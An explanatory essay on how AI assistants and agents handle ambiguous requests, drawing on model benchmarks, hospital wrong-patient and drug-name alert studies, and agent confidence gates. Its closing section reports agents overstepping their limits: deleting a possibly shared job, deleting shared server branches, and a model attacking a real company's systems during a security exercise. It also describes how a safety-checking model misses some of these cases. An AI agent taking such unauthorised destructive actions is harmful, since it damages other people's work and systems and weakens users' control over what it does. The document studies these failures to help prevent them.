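Su and Cardie tested ten models on AmbigQA, a collection of trivia questions. The models rarely asked for clarification, even though they often recognised ambiguity, though not reliably, when asked about it. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 76% of the ambiguous questions but also called 52% of the clear ones ambiguous. If one question in ten were ambiguous and GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it suspected ambiguity, about six of every seven clarifying questions would be unnecessary. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency, correctly identifying 94% of the clear questions but only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

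The models rarely asked for clarification, but they differed in when they asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones, so its requests gave no evidence that it detected ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often but more selectively, on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them answer more accurately but ask even less. On ambiguous questions, Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages also reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising ambiguous questions from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable. If so, an assistant that looks up "hydralazine" and finds a detailed page about it could be less likely to ask whether the user meant a different drug.

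The paper calls the two Claude models version 3.5, but an appendix table lists version 4.5. Either way, all ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Dutta and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that they also tended to answer immediately. On AmbigQA, only 31% and 32% of the two models' conversations had no wrong assumptions or unnecessary questions.

Those figures understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. The researchers turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 test cases, one for each possible meaning, all weighted equally. A model that always chose one meaning and never asked would be right in about 31% of cases, almost exactly these models' score. Real users mean the common interpretation more often, so a model that guessed it would do better with them.

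When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity it noticed, the average number of wrong assumptions it made fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the conversations became more than twice as long, and the model repeated questions that it had already asked or that the user had already answered.

A request for simple language can make models less careful. In *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), a conversation mentions a few things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then the user asks "Why can it fly?" When only one could fly, all five models responded appropriately at least 90% of the time. When two could, a good response had to ask which one the user meant, express uncertainty or cover both. GPT-4o did one of these in 81% of the English conversations.

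When the user also asked for simple language, even the best model gave a good response only 38% of the time on average across five languages. Nearly all the responses were direct answers. People who ask for a simple explanation of a medicine may be less likely to notice that it describes the wrong one.

### People often act first and check afterwards

People don't always ask about ambiguous references either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and told the other, the builder, what to build.

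The builders often asked about missing details, such as which colour to use, but hardly ever about an ambiguous "this" or "that". Instead, they usually placed some blocks and then asked a question such as "like that?" In one conversation, a builder misunderstood "the previous one". The architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed the mistake.

The researchers then gave several language models the same conversations up to the ambiguous instruction. For 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times, while the human builders never did. But the researchers had told the models that they must ask a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so this doesn't show that models are naturally more careful than people.

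Madge and colleagues also found that reasoning seemed to encourage relevant questions. The older Llama 2 13B asked none by default, one when told to think step by step, and three when also given an example. The example showed a builder asking which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so the model may have copied it.

Acting first made sense in Minecraft because the architect could spot a mistake and the builder could easily move the blocks. Similarly, an assistant can address a draft email to one Alex and let the user check it before it is sent.

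## Questions and confirmations that catch a wrong guess

A clarifying question is useful only if different candidates would lead to different answers. Suppose a user on a call with a client tells an assistant to "send them the Bell draft". The assistant finds three draft contracts for a client called Bell and one for another called Bellamy, and it doesn't know which client is on the call.

| Draft | Client | Month | Probability |
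|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bell | March | 40% |
| B | Bell | April (first version) | 30% |
| C | Bell | April (second version) | 20% |
| D | Bellamy | March | 10% |

The assistant could ask "March or April?" or "Bell or Bellamy?"

### Choosing what to ask

Expected information gain measures how much uncertainty a question should remove. It uses entropy, the measure of spread from IntentSim, in units called bits:

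expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

The average gives more weight to more likely answers. The four drafts start with an entropy of 1.85 bits. One question has a 50% chance of the answer "March", which leaves A and D at 80% and 20% (0.72 bits), and a 50% chance of "April", which leaves B and C at 60% and 40% (0.97 bits). The other question has a 10% chance of the answer "Bellamy", which leaves only D (0 bits), and a 90% chance of "Bell", which leaves A, B and C (1.53 bits).

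| | "March or April?" | "Bell or Bellamy?" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy now | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Average entropy after the answer | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Expected information gain | 1.00 | 0.47 |

A two-way question gains the most when both answers are equally likely, so asking about the month looks twice as good. But information gain treats all mistakes as equally bad. Sending Bell an old version of its own contract is a nuisance, with a harm of 1, while sending one client the other's prices might have a harm of 100. If the assistant guesses A without asking, the expected harm is 10.5. After each question, it falls to:

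after asking about the month = 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 1 = 10.2

after asking about the client = 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.5

The month barely helps, because the two drafts the assistant most needs to tell apart are both from March. Information gain is a good guide when mistakes are about equally harmful. Otherwise, the assistant should ask whichever question leaves the lowest expected harm.

The user also has to know the answer. If half of users can't remember the month, the expected gain from asking about it drops to 0.50 bits. With only four drafts, the assistant could list them all and find out which one the user means in one turn, but most people wouldn't tolerate reading a list of forty.

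### Wording the question

If the assistant asks "Which Alex?", the user learns only that it found more than one. A user who has forgotten about the second Alex might reply "Alex from work", which fits both. If it asks "Alex Kim in marketing or Alex Kumar in legal?", the user can see why it is asking and can answer more easily.

The question should name facts that separate the candidates and that the user is likely to know. Drug names alone may not be enough, because someone who has confused hydralazine with hydroxyzine can confuse them again when they see both. A better question is "Hydroxyzine is for itching and hydralazine is for blood pressure. Which name is on your bottle?" This tells the user how the drugs differ and has them check the label instead of relying on memory.

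Hospitals have tried more distinctive labels for newborns, who often have no first name yet. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe a clinician who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking "MC Jane Doe", meaning Jane Doe's male child, for the mother. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a 50-bed intensive care unit that replaced names like "Babygirl Jackson" with ones that include the mother's first name, like "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. The researchers compared the unit before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. American hospitals must now use distinctive names for newborns.

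### "Neither", and what a list gives away

A question that offers two candidates implies that one of them is right. A user who means a third may pick the closest, and the assistant will then treat a near-miss guess as confirmed. Even if an assistant builds its lists to contain the right candidate 95% of the time, one list in twenty won't contain it, so the question should end with something like "or someone else?" When the candidates are two nearly identical drafts, "either is fine" is also a useful option.

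Listing candidates can also reveal private information. Suppose a caller asks a hospital's assistant to move Sam Carter's appointment, and it replies, "Sam Carter in oncology or Sam Carter in the fertility clinic?" The caller now knows which departments are treating two patients, and may have no right to know about either. The assistant should instead ask the caller for a detail, such as a date of birth, and compare it with the records. This takes more effort than choosing from a list, but it doesn't reveal anything about either patient's care.

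The same problem can arise with a user's own contacts if the assistant speaks aloud in a shared car or the user is sharing their screen. Identifying someone as "the Alex you emailed this morning" may then be safer than giving their job title or the subject of their last message.

### Why people approve the wrong choice

"Send this to Alex?" can't reveal a wrong guess because it fits both Alexes. "Send this to Alex Kumar?" includes the surname the user needs, but a user who expects to see the right name may approve it without reading past "Alex".

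The people who most need the check may be the least likely to read it. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) points out that a hurried, distracted clinician may be more likely to order the wrong drug and less likely to notice the mistake when an alert appears.

Reading carefully doesn't help if the user has the wrong name in mind. The person with the itch can sincerely answer yes to "Do you mean hydralazine?" The confirmation needs to include a detail that could reveal the mistake, as in "Hydralazine, the blood-pressure medicine?"

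Hospitals have tested whether the form of a confirmation matters. Doctors sometimes order a test or a drug in the wrong patient's record, much as an assistant might write to the wrong Alex. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians, who placed orders in 901,776 sessions. According to Columbia University's description of the checks, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before placing an order. A third had no extra check.

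The researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. The single click reduced the odds of this by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Both groups had to stop, so typing probably worked better because clinicians had to produce the details instead of just approving them. More than half of the errors still remained. A clinician who copies the details from the screen without thinking about the patient gets little benefit.

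*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* found that typing the details added 6.6 seconds per session. At another hospital, a similar check took 6.2 seconds on average, but 4.0 for clinicians who were used to it. Columbia University puts the usual rate of wrong-patient orders at 58 per 100,000. If typing prevents 40% of them, preventing one takes up to eight hours of clinicians' time, and less where they place several orders in one session. Spending that much time is reasonable in a hospital, where a wrong order can kill someone, but it is far too much to prevent one wrong lunch invitation.

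### Showing a face

A patient's photograph on the screen can expose a mistake without interrupting anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers 2,558,746 orders in a Boston emergency department, 23% of them for patients whose photograph was on display. There were 133 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, clinicians and circumstances, the odds of a wrong-patient event were 43% lower with a photograph. The cameras and accessories cost less than $1,600.

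The photographs weren't randomly assigned, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. But those patients had fewer wrong-patient orders, so this difference made the photographs look less effective than they were. Other differences that the researchers didn't measure could still have affected the result. Across all 27.6 million orders in the hospital, the reduction was smaller, at 23%.

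*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result at three children's hospitals. In 3.4 million ordering sessions, the odds of a wrong-patient event were 40% lower when the record contained a photograph. The overall rate fell from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions after the hospitals introduced photographs widely. The hospitals didn't photograph babies under six months old, who may be the hardest to tell apart. Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have a photograph, so they benefited less.

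The updated American guidance that Weatherford and colleagues describe now strongly recommends photographs. It also drops an earlier recommendation that clinicians keep only one patient's record open at a time. A randomised trial found that this limit didn't reduce errors, and clinicians reported risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login.

An assistant can similarly show a recipient's photograph and department next to a draft email, or the first page of a file it is about to send. This lets the user notice a mistake without answering a question. It works less well when the user doesn't know what the right choice looks like, as with an unfamiliar tablet.

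### Asking what a drug is for

Galanter and colleagues studied alerts at the University of Illinois hospital that appeared when a doctor ordered one of a selected group of drugs and the patient's record had no matching diagnosis. Each alert listed possible diagnoses. The doctor could add one to the record, click "OK" to ignore the alert, or cancel the order. The hospital had introduced the alerts to make its records more complete, but the researchers wanted to know whether the alerts also caught mix-ups between drug names.

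They analysed 127,458 alerts from April 2006 to February 2012. Doctors and other prescribers abandoned 2,410 of the orders. In 731 of those cases, the same person ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes. Two clinicians then reviewed the records separately, and the researchers counted a case as an error only if neither reviewer found a plausible reason for the first drug. That left 176 intercepted errors, or one for every 724 alerts.

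The average hides large differences between drugs. The table shows some of the orders that prescribers abandoned and the drugs they ordered instead.

| Abandoned order | Replacement | Intercepted errors | Alerts for the first drug | Alerts per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitroprusside | nitroglycerin | 6 | 19 | 3 |
| fluticasone | fluticasone nasal | 100 | 4,565 | 46 |
| metoprolol | metoclopramide | 16 | 9,936 | 621 |
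| hydralazine | diphenhydramine | 6 | 4,346 | 724 |
| hydralazine | hydroxyzine | 2 | 4,346 | 2,173 |
| simvastatin | simethicone | 1 | 13,625 | 13,625 |

More than half of the intercepted errors involved two forms of the same drug, fluticasone. Excluding fluticasone, the hospital needed about 1,600 alerts to catch each error. Nitroprusside, a rarely used drug for dangerously high blood pressure, had a far higher rate, with six errors caught in 19 alerts, although that sample is too small for a precise estimate. The alert for simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, interrupted people 13,625 times and caught one error.

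By the expected-harm rule, a nitroprusside alert at these rates is justified if a mistake is just over three times as bad as an interruption, while a simvastatin alert is justified only if a mistake is at least 13,625 times as bad. Nitroprusside and fluticasone together accounted for less than 4% of the alerts but 60% of the intercepted errors.

Choosing the right targets from a published list would be harder. Of the 39 pairs of names that people confused, 36 were missing from the most widely circulated list of confused drug names. The three listed pairs, including hydralazine and hydroxyzine, accounted for only six of the 176 errors. Some of the unlisted pairs, such as atorvastatin and multivitamin, don't look very alike, so the person may have clicked the wrong line of a menu. Twenty-eight of the 39 pairs came up only once, and no list could include every slip of that kind. An assistant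 that uses the published lists to find extra candidates shouldn't assume an unlisted name is safe.

### Would people have caught these errors anyway?

The Illinois study had no comparison group, so some prescribers might have noticed their mistakes without an alert. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports a later study that compared the periods before and after similar alerts began in two health systems.

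Before the alerts, prescribers abandoned an order and chose a similarly named drug 280 times per 100,000 orders that would have triggered an alert. Afterwards, they did so 373 times. So the alerts appear to have helped them catch 93 more wrong-drug errors per 100,000 orders, or one for every 1,075, while about three-quarters of the catches might have happened anyway. The alerts also seemed to help with wrong-patient errors, as prescribers abandoned an order and placed it for someone else 276 times per 100,000 orders, up from 156. Counting both kinds of error, prescribers caught one more for about every 470 orders.

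These figures are uncertain, partly because a computer program identified the events. In the Illinois study, clinicians confirmed only 176 of the 731 cases that a similar program found. Lambert also expected prescribers to cancel fewer orders after signing them, because the alerts would already have caught the mistakes. But the number of wrong-patient cancellations didn't change, and wrong-drug cancellations fell only gradually. The alerts probably helped people notice some mistakes sooner, but the study doesn't show how many patients they protected.

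The alerts were easier to justify because they also led prescribers to add missing diagnoses to the record, about 65,000 times per 100,000 orders, up from about 20,000. In one of the systems, prescribers could also choose "not applicable" and type their own reason. An assistant can look for questions that similarly serve two purposes. Asking what a medicine is for can reveal a confused name and help the assistant give better advice.

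### Alert fatigue

The main objection to all these checks is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines, and that staff overrode 95% of the alerts. Inpatient orders averaged more than three alerts per medicine.

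Clinicians can override many alerts without being careless. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors often knew, for example, that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. But a person who correctly dismisses dozens of alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it, even if that one matters. OpenAI warned of the same risk with repeated confirmations.

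Dutch pharmacies limited their alerts for this reason. For *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* (2018), Campmans, van Rhijn and colleagues surveyed 269 pharmacists and technicians about software that warned of only eight pairs of drugs whose names get confused. The alert named both drugs, appeared only the first time a patient received the drug, and closed with a single click. Of the 230 people who had noticed it, about three-quarters said they checked the drug, and 9% said it had prevented an error in their pharmacy.

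People who liked the alerts may have been more willing to answer the survey, and a pharmacy can't easily know which errors it would have made without the alerts. But the respondents' preferences are still informative, since 97% wanted the alert for dexamethasone and dexamphetamine, compared with 68% for hydrochlorothiazide and hydroxyzine. The researchers suggest that the second alert was less popular because pharmacies handle those drugs so often. People tolerate a warning more readily if they rarely see it.

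Each unnecessary question makes people less likely to read the next one, so a developer who judges questions one at a time will approve too many. At the Illinois hospital, the simvastatin alert accounted for 11% of the interruptions but caught only one of the 176 intercepted errors. Removing it might have led people to read the other alerts more carefully.

### When a model asks about everything

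Language models can wear people out in a similar way, as GPT-5.4 did when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask about every ambiguity. They tried this instruction on trivia, database queries and charts, and compared it with eight rules about when and how to ask. The table shows the average conversation length and how often the final answer was right.

| Task | No instruction | Always clarify | Eight rules |
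|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 1.9 turns, 63.5% right | 4.2 turns, 59.8% right | 2.1 turns, 64.7% right |
| Database queries | 1.8 turns, 66.2% right | 3.3 turns, 61.7% right | 2.0 turns, 68.7% right |
| Charts | 1.8 turns, 69.5% right | 2.3 turns, 70.1% right | 2.1 turns, 69.3% right |

Always clarifying made conversations longer in all three tasks. It made answers less accurate for trivia and database queries, and the small gain for charts was within the variation the researchers saw when they repeated a test.

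Many of the extra questions were poor. The model sometimes kept asking about finer distinctions on the same point after the user had said what they meant. It also asked "is this what you mean?" when it had understood correctly.

To write the eight rules, the researchers used an AI coding tool to look for such mistakes in 600 earlier conversations. Under the rules, the model should ask only about real ambiguities, ask about all of them in one message, accept each answer as final, and not assume the best-known meaning when a less common one is possible. With these rules, the share of conversations free of wrong assumptions and unnecessary questions rose from 32% to 39% for trivia, from 36% to 45% for database queries, and from 20% to 32% for charts. The earlier conversations came from the same three sets of tasks as the test, so the rules may work less well on other tasks. All the test requests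 were ambiguous, so the results don't show whether the model would ask needless questions about clear ones.

The test probably understates the value of asking when a mistake is hard to spot. The simulated user always noticed and corrected the model's wrong assumptions, usually in one more turn, but a real user may not notice a near-miss guess. In trivia conversations, the model made an average of 0.68 wrong assumptions per conversation with the eight rules, compared with 0.28 when it always asked. Always asking added about four turns for each wrong assumption it avoided, which is a lot for a trivia question but very little when the mistake could involve a dangerous medicine.

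One of the rules is that the model must never ask "just to confirm". That makes sense for trivia, but a second check of a different kind can still be worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic.

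## Agents that act on the wrong person, file or record

When an assistant gives the dose of the wrong drug, the user can still notice the mistake when reading the answer or before taking the tablet. An agent is an assistant that can also use tools such as email, calendars and databases, so it can act on the wrong person, file or record before the user sees anything. If it emails a list of job losses to the wrong Alex, that person may have read it by the time the agent reports "Sent to Alex Kumar". If it deletes the wrong file, the user may not find out until they look for it weeks later.

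### The right tool on the wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri judge an agent's action by its tool and its entity. The tool is correct if it does the kind of thing the user asked for, and the entity is correct if the action affects the person or thing the user meant. An agent asked to move a meeting can therefore move the right meeting, move the wrong one, do something else to the right one, or do something else to the wrong one.

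| | Right meeting | Wrong meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool | moves the meeting the user meant | moves a different meeting |
| Wrong tool | cancels the meeting the user meant | cancels a different meeting |

An agent that moves a different meeting from the one the user meant has taken a wrong-entity action, which is the right kind of action carried out on the wrong target. Most tests of agents check whether the agent picked a suitable tool, filled in its fields correctly and finished the task. Suresh Babu and Indukuri argue that such tests can miss this mistake.

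Many requests contain more than one reference. To carry out "Send Alex the latest launch document", an agent has to identify both the right person and the right document, and a mistake about either makes the action wrong. If an agent resolves each reference correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right about 90% of the time. With five references, it gets them all right about 77% of the time.

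### A gate between choosing and acting

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate that holds an action back until the agent knows what it is acting on. Each tool has a list of the things it needs. Sending an email requires a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional. The agent searches for everything each reference could plausibly mean and gives every candidate a score from 0 to 1. The gate then applies the same two tests that can separate similar drug names:

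best score > τ

best score − runner-up's score > δ

Here τ is the minimum score and δ is the minimum lead. If every required reference meets both minimums, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks a question or defers the action.

Suppose a user says "email Alex about the launch", and the contacts include Alex Kim in marketing and Alex Kumar in legal. The scores below are invented, and the example uses a minimum score of 0.80 and a minimum lead of 0.10.

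| What the agent knows | Kim | Kumar | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first name | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | search further |
| Both have written about the launch this week, Kim more often | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 | ask |
| The user has answered "marketing" | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | send to Kim |

An agent that took the best search match would email Kim, but Kim's lead over the next match is too small to pass the gate. The agent also records why it settled on Kim, so anyone who later questions the email can see the reason.

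An agent can leave an optional field empty, but any value it enters there should get the same check as a required one. Sending the wrong attachment to the right Alex can also leak information.

### What happened in 1,800 runs

To test the gate, Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. They tested six methods by running every task on five models, including Claude Opus, Amazon Nova Premier and Llama 3.3 70B, for 300 runs per method.

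Four methods were baselines that had to act. One gave the model only the request, the tools and the data. Two hid tools that seemed irrelevant, one judging by meaning and the other by which tool the task needed next. The fourth showed the model a list of candidates. The other two methods were gates, one of which also required recorded evidence for each choice. For the gates, the researchers put the rule into the models' instructions and had the models compare the candidates, without a program to calculate scores.

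| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Filter tools by meaning | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Filter tools by next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Show candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No model chose the wrong tool in the 1,800 runs, so every failure in the baselines was a wrong-entity action. Showing the models the candidates made no difference to the overall rate of these failures. A model that is shown two people called Alex still has to determine whether it has enough information to choose between them.

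The 26% needs some unpacking, because the mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of task. The published percentages imply these counts for the models that acted directly:

| Kind of task | Runs | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar tasks that depend on timing | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks with no single right target | 25 | 25 |
| Shared names, or one name used in several systems | 65 | 13 |
| Everything else | 170 | 0 |

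The baselines could not succeed in the 25 runs with no single right target. One such task was to delete an old launch plan when there were several. The researchers reasonably counted any deletion as wrong, but they had also barred the baselines from asking. A third of the direct method's mistakes therefore came from the rules of the test. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that the same models might have done better if allowed to ask.

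All five models got all eight calendar tasks wrong, typically by moving an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event itself. They may share a weakness with dates and meetings. But since the models come from three companies, the answer key may also be wrong to count the reference as clear. The paper concedes that other annotators might disagree about which references are clear. In the remaining 235 runs, the direct method chose the wrong target 13 times (5.5%).

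### What the gate costs

The confidence gate prevented every wrong-entity action, but it completed only 95 of its 300 runs. It correctly deferred in another 25 because there was no single target, which brings the paper's "safe success" rate to 40.0%. In the other 180 runs (60%), it deferred even though the referent was recoverable according to the answer key.

The paper nevertheless reports an over-asking rate of 0%, because it counts only questions about tasks labelled unambiguous. If two people are called Alex but the calendar shows which one is working on the launch, the task is labelled "name collision", and asking which Alex is meant doesn't count as over-asking. If we count every time the gate deferred even though the target could be worked out from context, it over-asked in 180 of 275 runs, or about 65%. In at least 127 of those runs, the same model had picked the right target when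 it had to act.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a deferral. Let *H* be the harm from a wrong action and *d* the burden of a deferral, and assume that the user's reply settles the matter:

expected cost of acting directly = 0.26H

expected cost of the gate = 0.683d

The gate is better when *H* is more than 68.3/26, or about 2.6, times *d*. Opening the wrong document might be twice as much trouble for the user as answering a question, so the agent should open the most likely one. Sending a customer's contract to a competitor is thousands of times worse than a question, so the gate is much better in that case, even with its needless deferrals.

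The break-even of 2.6 depends on which ambiguous tasks the test included. Without the eight calendar tasks, it rises to at least 4.3. If we also leave out the tasks with no single right target, it rises to at least 10.8, because the gate then prevents only 13 mistakes while deferring at least 140 times. Adding clear requests makes little difference, since the direct method made no mistakes on those and the gate didn't defer.

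This calculation compares the gate only with never asking. A gate that deferred only in the 78 runs where the direct method went wrong would prevent the same harm with 127 fewer interruptions. No real gate will be that selective, but a developer can get closer by letting the required lead depend on the action, which is the expected-harm rule applied to tools. Suresh Babu and Indukuri already rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. With the same small lead, an agent could open a document without asking but ask before deleting it.

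### When the user is away

People often give an agent a long task and leave, so a question they could answer in a minute at their desk can hold up the work all night. If that makes a deferral 60 times as bad, the break-even rises from 2.6 to about 158, and the gate starts to seem not worth using even for fairly serious mistakes. But the agent has options besides waiting and guessing.

The agent can look for more context first. The invitation to the launch meeting may list only one Alex, and reading it takes seconds. This helps only if the new context distinguishes the candidates. Five more emails that mention "Alex" without a surname don't help the agent identify which Alex the user means.

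If the agent is still unsure, it can do everything except the final step and leave the email as a draft. OpenAI gave a similar rule to Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes an instruction to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects", such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. Operator wasn't supposed to ask before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart.

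OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists model mistakes as an area of risk. Sherwood News reports that in OpenAI's testing, Operator made consequential mistakes in 13 of 100 sample tasks, including emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. Models have improved a lot since then, so that rate is weak evidence about current agents.

Some actions have a reversible version. An agent told to delete the old draft can move it to an archive folder, and one told to send a message can schedule it for the next morning. Both leave time to correct a wrong choice, but only if the user finds out in time, so the agent should say at the top of its report that it was unsure which draft or recipient the user meant.

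The agent can also hold back only the uncertain part of a task. If it has to send a report to six people and is unsure only which Alex the user means, it can send five copies and leave the sixth as a draft. This works when the parts are independent. If every chart in the report depends on which of two sales files the user meant, the agent may do better to prepare the layout and wait.

Developers have started to write such rules down. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco reports finding an instruction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that tells the model the user isn't watching and can't answer. It continues: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." Under this instruction, the agent should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco, who was sitting at the computer and wanted to answer questions, objected that the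 premise was false and that the agent kept going in unwanted directions. The rule suits an absent user, but an agent needs to know whether the user is actually absent, since even a reversible mistake wastes time until someone notices it.

Claude Code also has a setting that lets the agent continue if nobody answers its question within a chosen time. Tsukuboshi, in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, notes that the default is "never" and advises choosing the time to suit the task. The type of action matters at least as much as the time. An agent that asked which file to read can reasonably continue with its best guess, but one that asked which file to delete should leave both files alone, because the user's silence doesn't show which one they meant.

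### When to ask during a long task

An agent that asks at the start may ask for something it would soon have found itself. If it waits, it may do an hour of work based on the wrong file. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an answer is at different points in a task. They gave agents 84 versions of office, coding and tool-use tasks with a piece of information missing, prevented them from asking for it, and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally took.

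The effect was clearest in short tool-use tasks. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, depending on whether the missing information was the goal (what the user wanted made) or an input (which data to use).

| When the agent got the information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
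| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs, the closest match to "which file do you mean?", stay useful until about halfway. The evidence for that is thin, because the input column covers 28 combinations of task and model, and the gap between 36% and 33% amounts to about one of them. The clear gain came from an answer in the first tenth of the task.

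On 18 code-repair tasks, by contrast, information about inputs helped even when it came after 90% of the work, raising the success rate from 63% to 75%. On simulated office tasks, timing made little difference, partly because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. So the paper's warning that a late answer is worse than none doesn't hold for every kind of task, although asking early was rarely a mistake.

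When left to decide whether to ask, the models asked late or not at all. In 300 further sessions with incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh given that every task was incomplete. All three models are now about a year old.

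The study measured whether the agent eventually finished the task, not whether it did damage on the way. An answer from the user 10% of the way through a task can come in time to correct a report, but not to stop an email the agent sent at 5%. If an action can't be undone, the agent has to ask before taking it, however early or late in the task that is.

An agent can replace several early questions with one plan that names the file and person it will act on, such as "I'll update the April draft and send it to Alex Kim". People seem to read plans more critically than individual permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission prompts. More critical reading explains only part of the difference, because a plan contains more to disagree with and most prompts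 concern harmless commands.

### Incidents in which the words were ambiguous

Two examples adapted from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior began with a vague reference. In the one described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else, because the agent matched only the name and ignored "my", the best clue in the request. It could have listed the user's own jobs first and, if there was more than one, asked which to cancel.

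In the other example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, with copies on the user's machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected them by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Here it was unclear which group of branches the user meant, and the agent chose the group whose deletion would affect other people. Anthropic gives few details of either case, so it isn't clear how much damage resulted.

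In response, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. It would block both of these actions because the user never specified the target. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If no user is available, the program ends.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of the agent's searches. Anthropic hides those results so that malicious text in a file can't influence the check. As a result, if the agent deletes "job abc123", the checker can't determine whether the agent found that ID in the list of jobs or made it up. Even if it detects that the user didn't name the job, it can't determine which job the user meant.

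The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. People may do worse than the checker. In Anthropic's later study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands in permission prompts, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the checker.

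A case of mistaken identity became public in July 2026. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, had invented a target company for an exercise, but the name matched a real one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 targeted the real company. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison (2026), the instructions said that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. The model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

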